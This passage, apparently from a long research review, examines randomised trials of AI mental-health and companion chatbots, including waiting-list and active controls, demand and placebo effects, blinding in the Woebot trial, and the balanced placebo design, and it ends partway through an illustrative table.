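| Difference due to access | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 (0–100, higher is better) | +5.5 | +5.7 | +4.6 |
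| PHQ-8 depression (0–24) | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| GAD-7 anxiety (0–21) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| PSS-4 stress (0–16) | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Mental health index | +0.31 SD | +0.32 SD | +0.25 SD |
| Saw a therapist in the past month | +3 points | +5 points | +8 points |
| *Share of the access group using the app that week* | 56% | 36% | 10% |

Across all three surveys, 50% of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group. Severe depression was also 2.7 percentage points less common among women with access, so the app does not seem to have made some women much worse while improving the average. In weekly text messages, women with access were also more likely to choose a happy emoji, by about 10 percentage points after one week and about 20 points in weeks four to six, after which the gap narrowed.

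Women with access also reported less loneliness, more exercise and fewer missed days of work. Angelucci and colleagues use these results to estimate that the app's benefits were worth about 400 times its cost of 6 dollars per woman. Nearly all of that figure comes from valuing the fall in self-reported depression at 100,000 dollars per healthy year of life. Counting only the reduction in missed work gives a ratio of about 6. If part of the fall in depression were a demand effect, the larger ratio would shrink in proportion.

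### Falling use and a second random draw

The share of the access group who opened the app fell quickly, from 82% in the first week to 10% by week 26. Women who had access for the full six months used it for about four hours altogether, yet most of the benefit was still there at the end.

After three months, the researchers randomised the access group again to test whether continued access mattered. Half kept the whole app for another three months, and the other half kept only the mood diary. The extension raised average use by 68 minutes, or 39%, but did not raise wellbeing. Women with the extension scored 0.03 SD lower on the mental health index than those without it, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.10.

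This result suggests that a company shouldn't treat hours of use as a measure of benefit. The trial is a weaker test of whether using the app matters at all, because the second draw came after most women had lost interest and changed their use by only about an hour. A gain of 0.1 SD also remains possible. A better test would have ended access for some women after two weeks, while most were still using the app.

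Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early and kept them up. At two and six months, women with access wrote about their feelings and followed a sleep routine on more days each week than the control group, and they did more breathing exercises. In a statistical analysis, better sleep and healthier behaviour accounted for 34% to 48% of the gain in mental health. That analysis assumes nothing else affects both habits and mood, and the women reported both in the same surveys. A woman who felt better for any reason might well exercise more and sleep better.

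Women who used the app more did not benefit noticeably more. The estimated benefit was only 0.01 SD larger for women at the 75th percentile of use in the first month (151 minutes) than for those at the 25th (20 minutes). This fits the researchers' explanation if the useful lessons can be learned in 20 minutes. It also fits a placebo effect, because the belief that help has arrived does not depend on minutes of use.

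### More therapy, and surprised forecasters

In the Mexico trial, people with access to the app were more likely to see a therapist than those without it, contrary to the worry that AI support keeps people away from therapy. The difference grew from 3 percentage points at one month to 8 at six months, and the increase came almost entirely from women who started with moderate or severe distress. Only four women found a therapist through the app, so the researchers suggest that feeling somewhat better made it easier to seek care, or made therapy more useful.

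Another possible explanation is that women on the waiting list, who knew a free app was coming, put off therapy until it arrived. The share of them seeing a therapist stayed at about 15% throughout, but it might otherwise have risen. In either case, the extra therapy explains at most 5% of the benefit in the researchers' analysis. By contrast, the Israeli students with Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, according to Dolan. Both findings may be right, because intentions and visits are different outcomes and the students were less distressed than many of the Mexican women.

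Before publishing, Angelucci and colleagues also asked 126 people to forecast the results. The median expert predicted a gain in mental health of 0.13 SD after three weeks and 0.12 SD after eight, less than half of what the trial found at one and two months. The experts were roughly right about how many women would use the app, so low expected usage doesn't explain their low forecasts. The researchers conclude that the app worked better than experts believed, but the experts might also have been right about the app and underestimated how much attention, hope and politeness would add to the women's scores.

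### Four checks for demand effects

Angelucci and colleagues argue that demand effects are unlikely to explain their results, and they give four reasons.

Women with access slept about 10 minutes longer a night. This outcome is hard to manipulate because the researchers calculated it from reported bedtimes and waking times instead of asking how well the women slept, and few people would think of shifting their bedtime to please a researcher. But the times are still self-reports, and by six months the difference in sleep was no longer statistically significant.

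The cognitive tasks are the only outcomes in this check that don't rely on self-report. In one, participants counted zeros in a grid against the clock. In the other, an emotional Stroop task, they named the colour of neutral and upsetting words as fast as they could. Women with access were about 2% faster on upsetting words at one month, but not at two or six months. Across all surveys, the combined effect on the tasks was 0.03 SD and not significant. This result doesn't support the self-reported gains, but it doesn't show that they are false either, since an app could improve someone's mood without making her faster at naming colours.

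The next check uses a personality questionnaire from the start of the trial that measures social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light. If demand effects drove the results, women with high scores should have reported larger gains. Their gains were 0.10 SD smaller, though the difference was only marginally significant. This is useful evidence against demand effects, but women with high scores may have understated their distress from the start, leaving them less room to report an improvement. Wanting to present oneself well also differs somewhat from wanting a researcher's app to succeed.

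The researchers also asked the women to rate the value of their contribution to the project from 0 to 10, and both groups averaged about 8.5. This makes it less likely that women with access felt better because the study made them feel important. The ratings are weak evidence about whether gratitude for the free app led these women to overstate how well they felt, because they could be grateful without feeling more valued than the other group.

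The fourth and most direct check is to tell a random subset of participants what result the researchers hope for. This follows the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth, who proposed creating a demand effect on purpose to see how large it can get. If people who are told the hypothesis hardly change their answers, people who only guessed it probably didn't change theirs much either. If the answers do change, the size of the change gives a rough upper limit on the bias.

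At the end of the final survey in Mexico, a random 20% of respondents learned that the researchers expected the app to improve wellbeing. Everyone then answered some of the questions again, including the PHQ-4, a four-item depression and anxiety scale scored from 0 to 12. A demand effect would have widened the gap between women with and without access among those who had heard the hypothesis, but the gap narrowed by 0.17 points.

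That number has a standard error of 0.34, so the 95% interval runs from a gap that widens by about 0.5 points to one that narrows by about 0.8. The app's effect on the same scale was 0.55 points, so the check is compatible with no demand effect and with one nearly as large as the whole benefit. Only about 320 women heard the hypothesis, which is too few to distinguish these possibilities. Telling half of the women the hypothesis would have reduced the standard error only to about 0.27. The researchers might have reduced it more by comparing each woman's second answers with those she had given earlier in the same survey.

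The timing also makes a null result more likely. The women had answered similar questions minutes earlier, and many people prefer not to contradict themselves so soon. Women who had already worked out the hypothesis would learn nothing from hearing it, although only 24% named a specific hypothesis when asked what the study was about.

The checks make it less likely that the reported benefit is mostly politeness. The effect lasted six months, and women who had lost most of the app three months earlier reported about as much benefit as those who still had it, which we would not expect if they were only being polite about a current gift. But the checks don't rule out a demand effect, and the most direct one is too imprecise to set a useful limit on its size.

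### Why the placebo effect remains

None of the four checks can detect a placebo effect, because people can experience one and still answer truthfully. Suppose a woman downloads the app, feels that she is finally doing something about her anxiety, and starts going out again. She sleeps longer and enjoys her days more. She answers every question truthfully, so telling her the hypothesis wouldn't change her answers, and she may have no particular wish to look good. Her improvement could also continue after she stops using the app, if going out again becomes a habit.

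Whether the source of a user's improvement matters depends on the decision being made. A hedonist would count the improvement whatever its source, and a government choosing between the app and nothing could reasonably do the same. But if another product that the user believed in would have helped as much, the improvement should not be credited to the AI. The control group in Mexico had neither the AI agent nor the exercises, and no new reason for hope. To separate the effects of these, researchers have to give the comparison group something to use and a reason to believe in it.

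## Trials with an active control

In a trial with an active control, the comparison group also gets something to do, such as reading self-help material or talking to a different chatbot. Researchers choose an activity that matches the AI system in some respects, usually the time it takes, the attention users get or their hope of feeling better. Anything both groups get equally can't explain a difference between them.

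### The same improvement without the agent

An older trial shows how much this can matter. *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran, Kubb and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 1,345 US adults to one of two kinds of free self-help. One group got Zenny, an automated WhatsApp agent that messaged them every day for a month and offered 40 modules on subjects such as relaxation and problem-solving. Zenny followed a decision tree, so it was far simpler than a chatbot built on a large language model. The other group got links to three collections of wellness resources, which the researchers picked because they covered similar topics and came from credible organisations.

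At the final survey, about 40 days later on average, the Zenny group's WHO-5 score had risen from 42.8 to 48.7, a gain of 0.26 SD (p < 0.001). The score of the group with the web links rose from 44.0 to 49.4, or 0.24 SD. Without this comparison, the agent would have appeared to cause the Zenny group's whole gain. After adjustment for starting scores, the two gains differed by about 0.2 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 3. An advantage as large as the 5.5 points that Angelucci and colleagues found over a waiting list therefore looks very unlikely here.

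Foran and colleagues conclude that Zenny was as effective as the online resources. That could mean that both helped or that neither did. Participants started with low scores, so regression to the mean might explain much of the rise in both groups. A third group with no resources would have helped show whether either helped, and the researchers recommend including one in future studies.

The trial is also a weak test of the effect of using Zenny for a month, because only 375 of the 949 people assigned to it used it in the first 30 days. Those who chatted with it did so on about four days. The researchers think that needing WhatsApp to use Zenny was a barrier for some people, whereas the web links needed only a browser.

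Bias is a less likely explanation for the result. Seven of the twelve authors worked at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, and participants knew which of the two programmes the researchers were interested in. Either fact might have biased the scores in Zenny's favour, but the two programmes still scored about the same.

### What each comparison holds constant

An active control has effects of its own, and the trial subtracts them:

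difference between groups = effect of the AI system's content − effect of the control activity's content + any remaining difference in attention, expectation and demand

The expected difference between the groups would be zero if Zenny's modules and the websites each raised WHO-5 scores by 4 points, and also if neither had any effect. How to interpret the result therefore depends on what the control group was doing.

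| The control group gets | Roughly the same in both groups | What the contrast tests |
|---|---|---|
| Online wellness resources | Self-help topics, the step of looking for help | Whether a conversational agent beats reading similar material |
| A daily journal entry | A daily routine, a moment of reflection | Whether an AI's replies add anything to writing about one's day |
| Word games | Time on a device, typing, novelty | Whether a chatbot does more than another daily pastime on a screen |
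| Neutral chat with the same AI | Time, novelty, a fluent and friendly partner | Whether discussing a problem with an AI beats discussing something else with it |
| A general chatbot | An AI conversation about one's own problems | Whether a specialised product beats a free, general one |
| A human peer | Daily messages with a partner who replies | Whether an AI is as good as a person |

A control that more closely matches the AI system rules out more rival explanations, but it can also hide more of the system's effect. If people benefit simply from being able to talk at any hour to something that replies patiently, a control group that has neutral chats with the same AI will get that benefit too, and the difference between the groups won't include it. A health service that now hands out leaflets would learn more from comparing the AI system with wellness resources.

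### Advice against small talk with the same AI

The trial of AI advice by Luettgau and colleagues, who work mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, used neutral chat as its control. The 2,302 participants had nine possible conditions, eight of which involved advice on health, careers or relationships. Those eight came from varying three features of the instructions to GPT-4o:

- an emphasis on safety, or only minimal safety instructions
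- specific, actionable advice, or general advice
- access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers, or no access.

This is a factorial design, which uses participants efficiently. Each condition had only about 256 people, but to test personalisation the researchers could compare all of the roughly 1,020 people whose chatbot had their details with the roughly 1,020 whose chatbot did not. They could use the same people to test the other two features. The comparison with the hobby chat was less precise because people discussed hobbies in only one of the nine conditions.

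The high rate of advice-following (75.6%) is less striking given that 59.5% of the control group said they had followed advice about their hobbies. The hobby chatbot also made suggestions, about 0.4 per exchange. Many people, then, will report following almost any advice from a chatbot, and talking about a personal problem added 16 percentage points. In the personal-problem group, personalisation raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the instructions on safety and actionability made no detectable difference.

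The researchers measured wellbeing with a combined score from 90 questionnaire items. Straight after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to −0.03. Scores of this kind usually have an SD near 1, so the gap was small. The fall is also relative to the hobby group, and Luettgau and colleagues think that chatting about hobbies gave people a brief lift, which 20 minutes discussing a strained marriage or a bad back probably doesn't. By the follow-up, the gap had almost disappeared.

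Personalisation had a small benefit at follow-up. People whose chatbot had their details scored 0.05 higher than other advice-takers (interval 0.01 to 0.08), but no higher than the hobby group (difference almost exactly zero, interval −0.06 to 0.06). The researchers suggest that personalisation offset some harm from dwelling on problems, rather than making people better off than they would otherwise have been. The benefit needs replicating before anyone relies on it, because the interval only just excludes zero and this was one of several comparisons.

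Participants also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The gap was nearly the same in the group that received advice on personal problems (1.00) and the group that received tips about hobbies (0.98). Without the hobby group, the advice group's ratings would have looked like evidence that AI advice on personal problems works. Luettgau and colleagues mention that some participants may report both following the advice and feeling better because they think the study expects it.

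The control group also guards against false alarms about harm. By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of participants in each condition had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety. Without the control group, which discussed hobbies, these cases could have been attributed to the chatbot's advice.

Both groups talked to GPT-4o, so the trial tests the effect of advice, not of AI itself. Wellbeing in both groups returned to roughly its starting level, which may suggest that neither conversation did lasting good, but this before-and-after comparison has the usual weaknesses. The dose was also tiny. Few people would expect one 20-minute talk with a friend to affect a wellbeing score three weeks later, even if the friendship was valuable.

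### Companions against word games, journals and strangers

Companion chatbots need a different kind of control because their makers promise company rather than advice. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over three weeks. Both activities are solitary and involve typing words. Both apps offer something new each day, give small rewards and advertise subscriptions. The main difference is that the games lack a partner who seems to care.

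The researchers were unusually strict about whether people did as asked. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, one researcher checked them all, and people earned bonuses for using their app on more days. The chatbot group used their app an average of 6.60 days a week and the games group 6.62, so low use, which weakened the trial of Zenny, can't explain the result.

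After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14 (1.95 against 1.46 on day 7, on a 1-to-5 scale), but not on day 21. This could mean that Replika made people keener to see others, or that it reminded them of what they lacked. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished the study, as the researchers had planned. With about 78 in each group, the study could easily have missed a benefit of 0.2 SD.

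Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on day 21), but they did not score significantly higher on the social health scale. The scale may have missed a real change, but it seems at least as likely that people who warm to a chatbot give it credit for things it did not do.

According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the university randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group wrote a sentence about their day, another texted an unfamiliar first-year student, and the third chatted with Sam, a bot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better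 for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* identifies the underlying model as GPT-4o mini, which is small and now dated.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who texted Sam, the AI, and among those who kept a journal, 404 Media reports. The comparison between Sam and the journal is more informative about AI. Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam, which took more time than writing a sentence in a journal and gave them far more attention, yet they ended up no less lonely than the journal writers.

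Sam did improve how students felt in the moment. They reported less negative mood after chatting with it than others did after journaling. A trial that ended there would have counted as a success for the chatbot, but a different outcome, measured in the same students two weeks later, suggested the opposite.

The advantage of a peer is harder to interpret. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, mentions that the paired students met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which nobody could do with Sam. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details at the end. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a possible new friend, not just with human-written messages. That is the right comparison for a student deciding how to spend her evening, but it doesn't separate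 the effect of sympathy coming from a human from the effects of meeting in person and possibly making a friend.

The researchers also propose that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards one another. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary how much support students gave. Most participants were also not very lonely to begin with. Dunn, the senior author, suggests in UBC's account that AI companions might be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer alternatives.

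### A specialised chatbot against a general one

Someone considering a therapy app can usually use a general chatbot for free, so the app's makers need to show that it helps more than the chatbot does. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial that tested this with ChatMind, an app that uses generative AI to deliver solution-focused therapy. In this therapy, the client describes a problem and looks for a small step that would improve things. For three weeks, 44 people were to complete three ChatMind sessions a week, and 60 were to talk to ChatGPT as often, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Another 43 only answered surveys.

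The trial drew all three groups from the same pool of volunteers, so it shows how the choice of control changes the result. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means fewer symptoms of depression.

| Contrast | Depression (PHQ-9) | Wellbeing (WHO-5) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind against surveys only | −0.47 | +0.12 |
| ChatGPT against surveys only | −0.44 | +0.20 |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | −0.03 | −0.07 |

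Compared with surveys only, ChatMind, which has therapy built into it, appears to reduce depression by nearly half a standard deviation. ChatGPT, which has no such design, did about as well. Without the ChatGPT comparison, ChatMind's makers could have attributed the reduction to the built-in therapy. On wellbeing, neither chatbot differed significantly from surveys only or from the other.

The control group in this trial was effectively a waiting list, because everyone got access to ChatMind after the three weeks. That access was the only incentive for taking part, and some volunteers came through another wellbeing app with the same parent company. Disappointment among people assigned to ChatGPT or to the surveys could therefore have made ChatMind look better by comparison, so it is a little more surprising that its results were close to ChatGPT's.

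The trial doesn't show that the two chatbots are equally good. The interval for the difference in depression runs from 0.46 SD in favour of ChatMind to 0.39 SD in favour of ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues planned the sample size around an effect of 1.24 SD, far larger than anyone should expect between two chatbots. On a second depression scale, neither chatbot group differed significantly from the group that only completed surveys. The dropout figures are also confusing. According to the text, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, which would leave 55 dropouts, but a table of participant characteristics lists 76.

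### Pooled results by type of control

Most meta-analyses, which average the results of many trials, combine trials with different kinds of control, so their averages don't show how much the choice of control matters or answer any of the questions in the table of comparison conditions. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025) gives an average fall in distress of 0.35 SD among adolescents and young adults, across 21 studies, relative to whatever control each study had. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026), a review of reviews, describes an earlier meta-analysis of 32 trials that found an average gain in wellbeing of 0.27 SD. Thirteen of those trials had passive controls, nine had active ones and eight gave the control group information. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational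 agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, make a similar criticism of earlier reviews and set out to separate the different controls.

One meta-analysis that does separate them has a puzzling result. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) splits trials by what the control group received and reports these effects on depression:

| Control group received | Studies | Effect on depression (SD) | 95% interval |
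|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 5 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.30 |
| A place on a waiting list | 3 | −0.19 | −0.33 to −0.05 |
| Conventional care | 2 | Not significant | – |

Because waiting can do harm, chatbots should look better against a waiting list than against a self-help book. Here, their effect looks nearly three times as large against the book. Taken literally, this would mean that reading about depression is worse than waiting. The intervals overlap only slightly, so chance does not easily explain the difference, though intervals based on so few studies are often too narrow.

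More likely, the trials differed in other ways. Nobody randomised the trials to their type of control, so comparing groups of trials has the same weakness as surveying users and non-users. The studies with books might have had more depressed participants or better chatbots. Trials like the one by Kuta and colleagues avoid this problem because any volunteer could have been given either control.

Reviewers have also paid less attention to wellbeing than to symptoms. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (2025), for example, left wellbeing and happiness out of its meta-analysis by design. Kuta and colleagues note that two earlier meta-analyses did include wellbeing, and that only one of them found short-term gains.

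### Equal expectations

*The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot et al., 2013) argues that researchers can credit a treatment with a greater improvement only if the active control group expected to improve as much as the treatment group. Matching time and attention is not enough, because people in a psychological trial nearly always know what they are doing, even if they don't know what the other group is doing, and they form a view about whether it will help. If one group expects more improvement than the other, the difference between their results still includes a placebo effect. According to the paper, hardly any psychological research meets this condition of equal expectations.

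Both groups have to expect the same benefit on the particular outcome being measured. Someone told to play Wordle every day might expect to get sharper but is unlikely to expect to feel less lonely, while someone told to chat with Replika could well expect to feel less lonely. If the Replika group had ended up less lonely, Guingrich and Graziano could not have ruled out expectation as the cause, even though they had matched the groups in many other ways.

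Unequal expectations are a bigger problem for positive results than for null ones. In the trials of Replika and Zenny, and in the hobby-chat trial, any difference in expectation probably favoured the AI condition or the advice, and neither came out ahead. An expectation working in the same direction as a real benefit is unlikely to hide it, although some of these trials were too small to detect a modest benefit. Unequal expectations could more easily explain the advantage of human peers in the UBC trial. A lonely student who meets a classmate and agrees to text her daily has good reason to hope for a friend, unlike one who has to write a sentence a day.

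Boot and colleagues recommend measuring expectations. In a chatbot trial, researchers could ask people how much they expect their loneliness, mood and sleep to change, after they learn which group they are in but before they start. The average answers should be close in both groups for every outcome that matters. Answers given halfway through are no substitute for these early ones, because they partly reflect how things have gone so far.

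Finding a mismatch in expectations costs less before the trial begins. Researchers can describe both activities to a few hundred people who won't take part and ask what each would do for them. If most expect the chatbot to ease loneliness and few expect the word games to, the researchers can look for another control, such as an online course on making friends. They can also avoid telling participants which programme they hope will do better. Participants in the trial of Zenny knew which one the researchers favoured.

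General attitudes to AI are a poor measure of expectation, because a person in the surveys-only group could be as enthusiastic about AI as someone with ChatMind and still expect no benefit from three weeks without it. Kuta and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes to AI and found them favourable, at 3.05 on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants who liked AI more were also more likely to answer the final survey.

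If the two groups' expectations differ, adjusting for them afterwards helps only a little. Suppose the chatbot group expects an improvement of 6 out of 10, the control group expects 4, and the chatbot group ends up 0.15 SD better off. If each extra point of expectation is associated with 0.05 SD more improvement, the 2-point difference might explain 0.10 SD of the result. But hopeful people may improve more for other reasons, such as being less depressed at the start, so 0.05 SD could far overstate the effect of expectation. To measure the effect of expectation itself, researchers have to randomly vary what they tell people about the same AI system.

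## Blinding, expectation and comparisons between versions of an AI

Drug researchers control for expectation by giving the comparison group a dummy pill that looks like the real one. This is a form of blinding, keeping participants, assessors or analysts from knowing who is in which condition. Participants who can't tell which pill they have will, on average, expect the same benefit and feel the same pull to please the researchers, so placebo and demand effects can't explain a difference between the groups.

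Researchers can't blind people to whether they have a chatbot. Patients can't see a pill working, but any effect a chatbot has on its users comes through words they read or hear. A placebo chatbot that replied as fluently and sensibly as the real one would be another chatbot, and users would soon notice if it replied badly.

### What researchers can still hide

Researchers can fairly easily hide which version of a chatbot someone has, because two versions can share a name and a screen and differ only in their instructions or underlying model. Labels need some care, because a participant who sees that she has the small, cheap model may like it less, whatever it writes. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), a paper on telling users how much energy AI models consume, argues that expectations can sway people's judgements of a model.

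Researchers can also withhold their hypothesis from participants. A consent form has to describe the tasks and the risks, but it can say the study is about how people use chatbots without mentioning that the researchers expect less loneliness. This reduces demand effects more than placebo effects, because someone who downloads an app for anxiety already knows what it is for.

If clinicians interview participants about their symptoms, researchers can avoid telling them who had the AI. Participants may reveal it by accident ("my chatbot suggested that too"), so it helps to ask them not to mention it, and to ask the clinicians afterwards to guess each person's group. These measures don't help with a questionnaire, because the participant is the assessor.

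Hiding group assignments from analysts takes almost no effort. They can work with groups labelled A and B and decide which participants to exclude before learning which group had the product. This stops them from leaning towards whichever analysis makes the product look best.

### The double-blind trial of Woebot

A trial of two versions of the mental health chatbot Woebot shows how much blinding is possible. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, randomly assigned 160 US adults to one of the versions for two weeks. 81 people got a version in which large language models generated text for the conversations, and 79 got a version that followed fixed rules. Both led users through the same short exercises, such as challenging a negative thought or listing three things they were grateful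 for. All the researchers worked for Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot.

An outside research company drew the random assignments. Each participant's access code was linked to a digit that stood for a version, and blinded staff had no access to the master list. Neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version.

Participants also guessed which version they had, and 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group were right. If there were only two possible answers, 66% of each group believed they had the generative version, and about half of all guesses were correct, as expected by chance. In that case, the guesses are not evidence that the blinding failed. If participants could also answer "don't know", the figures are harder to interpret.

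This success may not carry over to newer chatbots. The trial ran in October and November 2023 with models that are now very dated, and strict rules limited what the generative version could write. Someone who uses a current chatbot every day would probably recognise a rule-based one within minutes.

| Outcome | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8–32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
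| Problems it described correctly, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The generative version was much better than the rule-based one at describing users' problems back to them, yet its users were no more satisfied and felt no closer to it. This is a little surprising, since being understood is supposed to be much of what makes a therapist helpful. But the trial was small, and Campellone and colleagues did not design it to detect differences between the groups. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference in satisfaction runs from 2.5 points in favour of the rule-based version to 1.5 points in favour of the generative one. The researchers also reported no measure of wellbeing, so the trial is evidence that the blinding worked but not that either version improved users' wellbeing.

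### Better than the other version, or better than nothing?

At the end of the Woebot trial, 62% of the generative group and 66% of the rule-based group said they had become more comfortable with the use of AI in mental health. The researchers suggest that using the chatbots may have eased people's concerns, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so there is no group without one to compare them with.

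A blinded comparison between versions of a chatbot can't show whether either version is better for users than having no chatbot. Suppose version A leaves its users 4 points higher on the WHO-5 than version B. Compared with having no chatbot, A might raise scores by 9 points and B by 5, or A might lower them by 2 points and B by 6. A company could test hundreds of small changes, keep the better version every time, and never learn whether its users would be better off without the product.

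A trial comparing two versions of a chatbot can add a third group with no chatbot, to test whether either version is better for wellbeing than none. People in this group will know they have no chatbot, so comparisons with them won't be blind, but the comparison between the two versions still will be.

Blinding also doesn't keep expectations equal for the whole trial. If version A is warmer, its users may be more hopeful by the second week, and that hope may improve their wellbeing. Version A produces this extra hope, so it makes sense to include it in the effect.

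### Voice, text and the question of a proper placebo

The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who work at MIT and OpenAI, also compared versions of a chatbot. Each of the 981 participants used one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and had one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people each. The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

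The first version of the paper, from March 2025, stressed that participants were less lonely on average after four weeks, especially with the engaging voice, and that longer daily use could reinforce problems such as socialising less. The abstract revised in October 2025 instead reports the null result for the assigned conditions, but still links heavier use with worse outcomes.

Random assignment supports only the null result on voice and conversation type, and that result doesn't show that these features never matter. Each of the three formats had about 327 users, so a simple comparison of two formats has a margin of error of about 0.15 SD either way, although adjusting for starting scores would narrow it. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, so a different voice was a small change in their lives.

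In a 2025 commentary in Frontiers in Medicine, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues criticised the first version and asked what a proper placebo would be in such a trial. They argue that a waiting list wouldn't do, because it can't separate the effect of talking to an AI at all from the effect of a personal, emotionally meaningful conversation with one. Fang and colleagues used open-ended conversation as their reference group, but people in that group could talk about their private lives. Ophir and colleagues would have preferred the non-personal group as the reference.

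The commentary seems right to use non-personal conversation as a placebo if the question is whether personal conversation with an AI helps. Luettgau and colleagues used much the same logic when they compared advice with talk about hobbies. But non-personal conversation is a poor placebo for a companion chatbot as a whole, because a lonely man might enjoy the company just as much when discussing Roman history. The choice of reference group also matters less than the commentary implies. It determines which differences appear in a table, but anyone with the data can still compare the personal and non-personal groups.

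Ophir and colleagues rightly object that heavy use may be linked with loneliness because lonelier people spent more time with the chatbot, but one of their arguments for this is unsound. They imagine Jonny, a heavy user whose loneliness score improves from the maximum of 32 to 22. He is still lonelier than most people, so they argue that a model of final scores will link his heavy use with loneliness, even if it adjusts for starting scores.

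Jonny's result would count in the chatbot's favour in a model that adjusts for starting loneliness. Ophir and colleagues quote a coefficient of 0.877 for the starting score, which implies that someone who starts at 32 should finish at about 30 on average. Jonny finished far lower, at 22. But this adjustment can't account for something like a break-up in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and keener to talk.

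Ophir and colleagues also want the trial's main lesson to be that participants became less lonely on average. This is odd given their concern about placebos, because that finding is a before-and-after comparison with no group that lacked a chatbot. Their suggestion that future trials randomise the amount of use is more helpful. Fang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Changing only what people believe

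Researchers can measure the effect of expectation directly by giving everybody the same system and telling different groups different things about it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch and colleagues, 2022) did this with word puzzles. Some participants heard that a new AI system, which was actually a sham, would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty to help them do their best. Others heard that they would get no support. People who believed in the AI rated their own performance higher, but their error rate was no different.

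Before people talked to a mental health chatbot, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) described it to them as caring, manipulative or having no motives. Those who were told it was caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. But these were opinions of the chatbot, and users can hold them without feeling any better.

It may be hard to lower people's expectations of AI. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), participants did better and responded faster with a fake AI system even when the researchers had told them to expect it to perform badly. If this also holds for chatbots, saying in the consent form that the app may not help will do little to equalise expectations.

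The most recent experiment of this kind found a smaller effect. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did this three times: once without any supposed AI support, once with an "AI" that supposedly corrected jerky movements, and once with one that supposedly read signals from a sensor on the hand.

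The students' expectations rose from 3.6 out of 7 for the plain mouse to about 5.6 for each sham AI, but their speed, accuracy and reported effort were nearly the same in all three conditions. They rated the version with the sensor lowest for ease of use, at 73 out of 100 compared with 83 for the plain mouse, though the difference was significant in one statistical test and not in another. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

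In interviews, however, most of the students said they had noticed the AI's support. Some called the mouse "smoother" or "faster", and nobody suspected a trick. So people can sincerely describe a benefit from something that did nothing, even when their scores on a standard scale don't change. This is a reason to be wary of written testimonials in trials of wellbeing apps, such as those Cachia and colleagues collected from Flourish users.

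von Felten and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, with some experiments finding that a sham AI speeds people up and others finding no difference in their errors. None of this shows how much expectation adds to a wellbeing score after six weeks with a chatbot. A questionnaire about mood is closer to the self-ratings that rose in the puzzle experiment than to a count of errors, so it would be rash to assume that the answer is nothing.

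### The balanced placebo design

An experiment in which everyone uses the same sham system can measure the effect of belief, but it can't show what effect a real system has or whether belief makes that system work better. The balanced placebo design can measure all three by independently varying what people receive and what they are told they receive. Psychologists have used it to study alcohol, giving people either vodka and tonic or plain tonic and telling half of each group that the drink contained vodka.

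A blinded trial of a chatbot has to give every participant a chatbot. Suppose half the participants get one that helps them work through their problems, and half get one that only makes small talk. The researchers tell half of each group that their chatbot should improve their wellbeing, and tell the rest that they are helping to test conversation software. The table gives invented average changes in WHO-5 wellbeing scores after six weeks.

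| | Told it should help | Told it is a software test |
|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | +9 | +5 |
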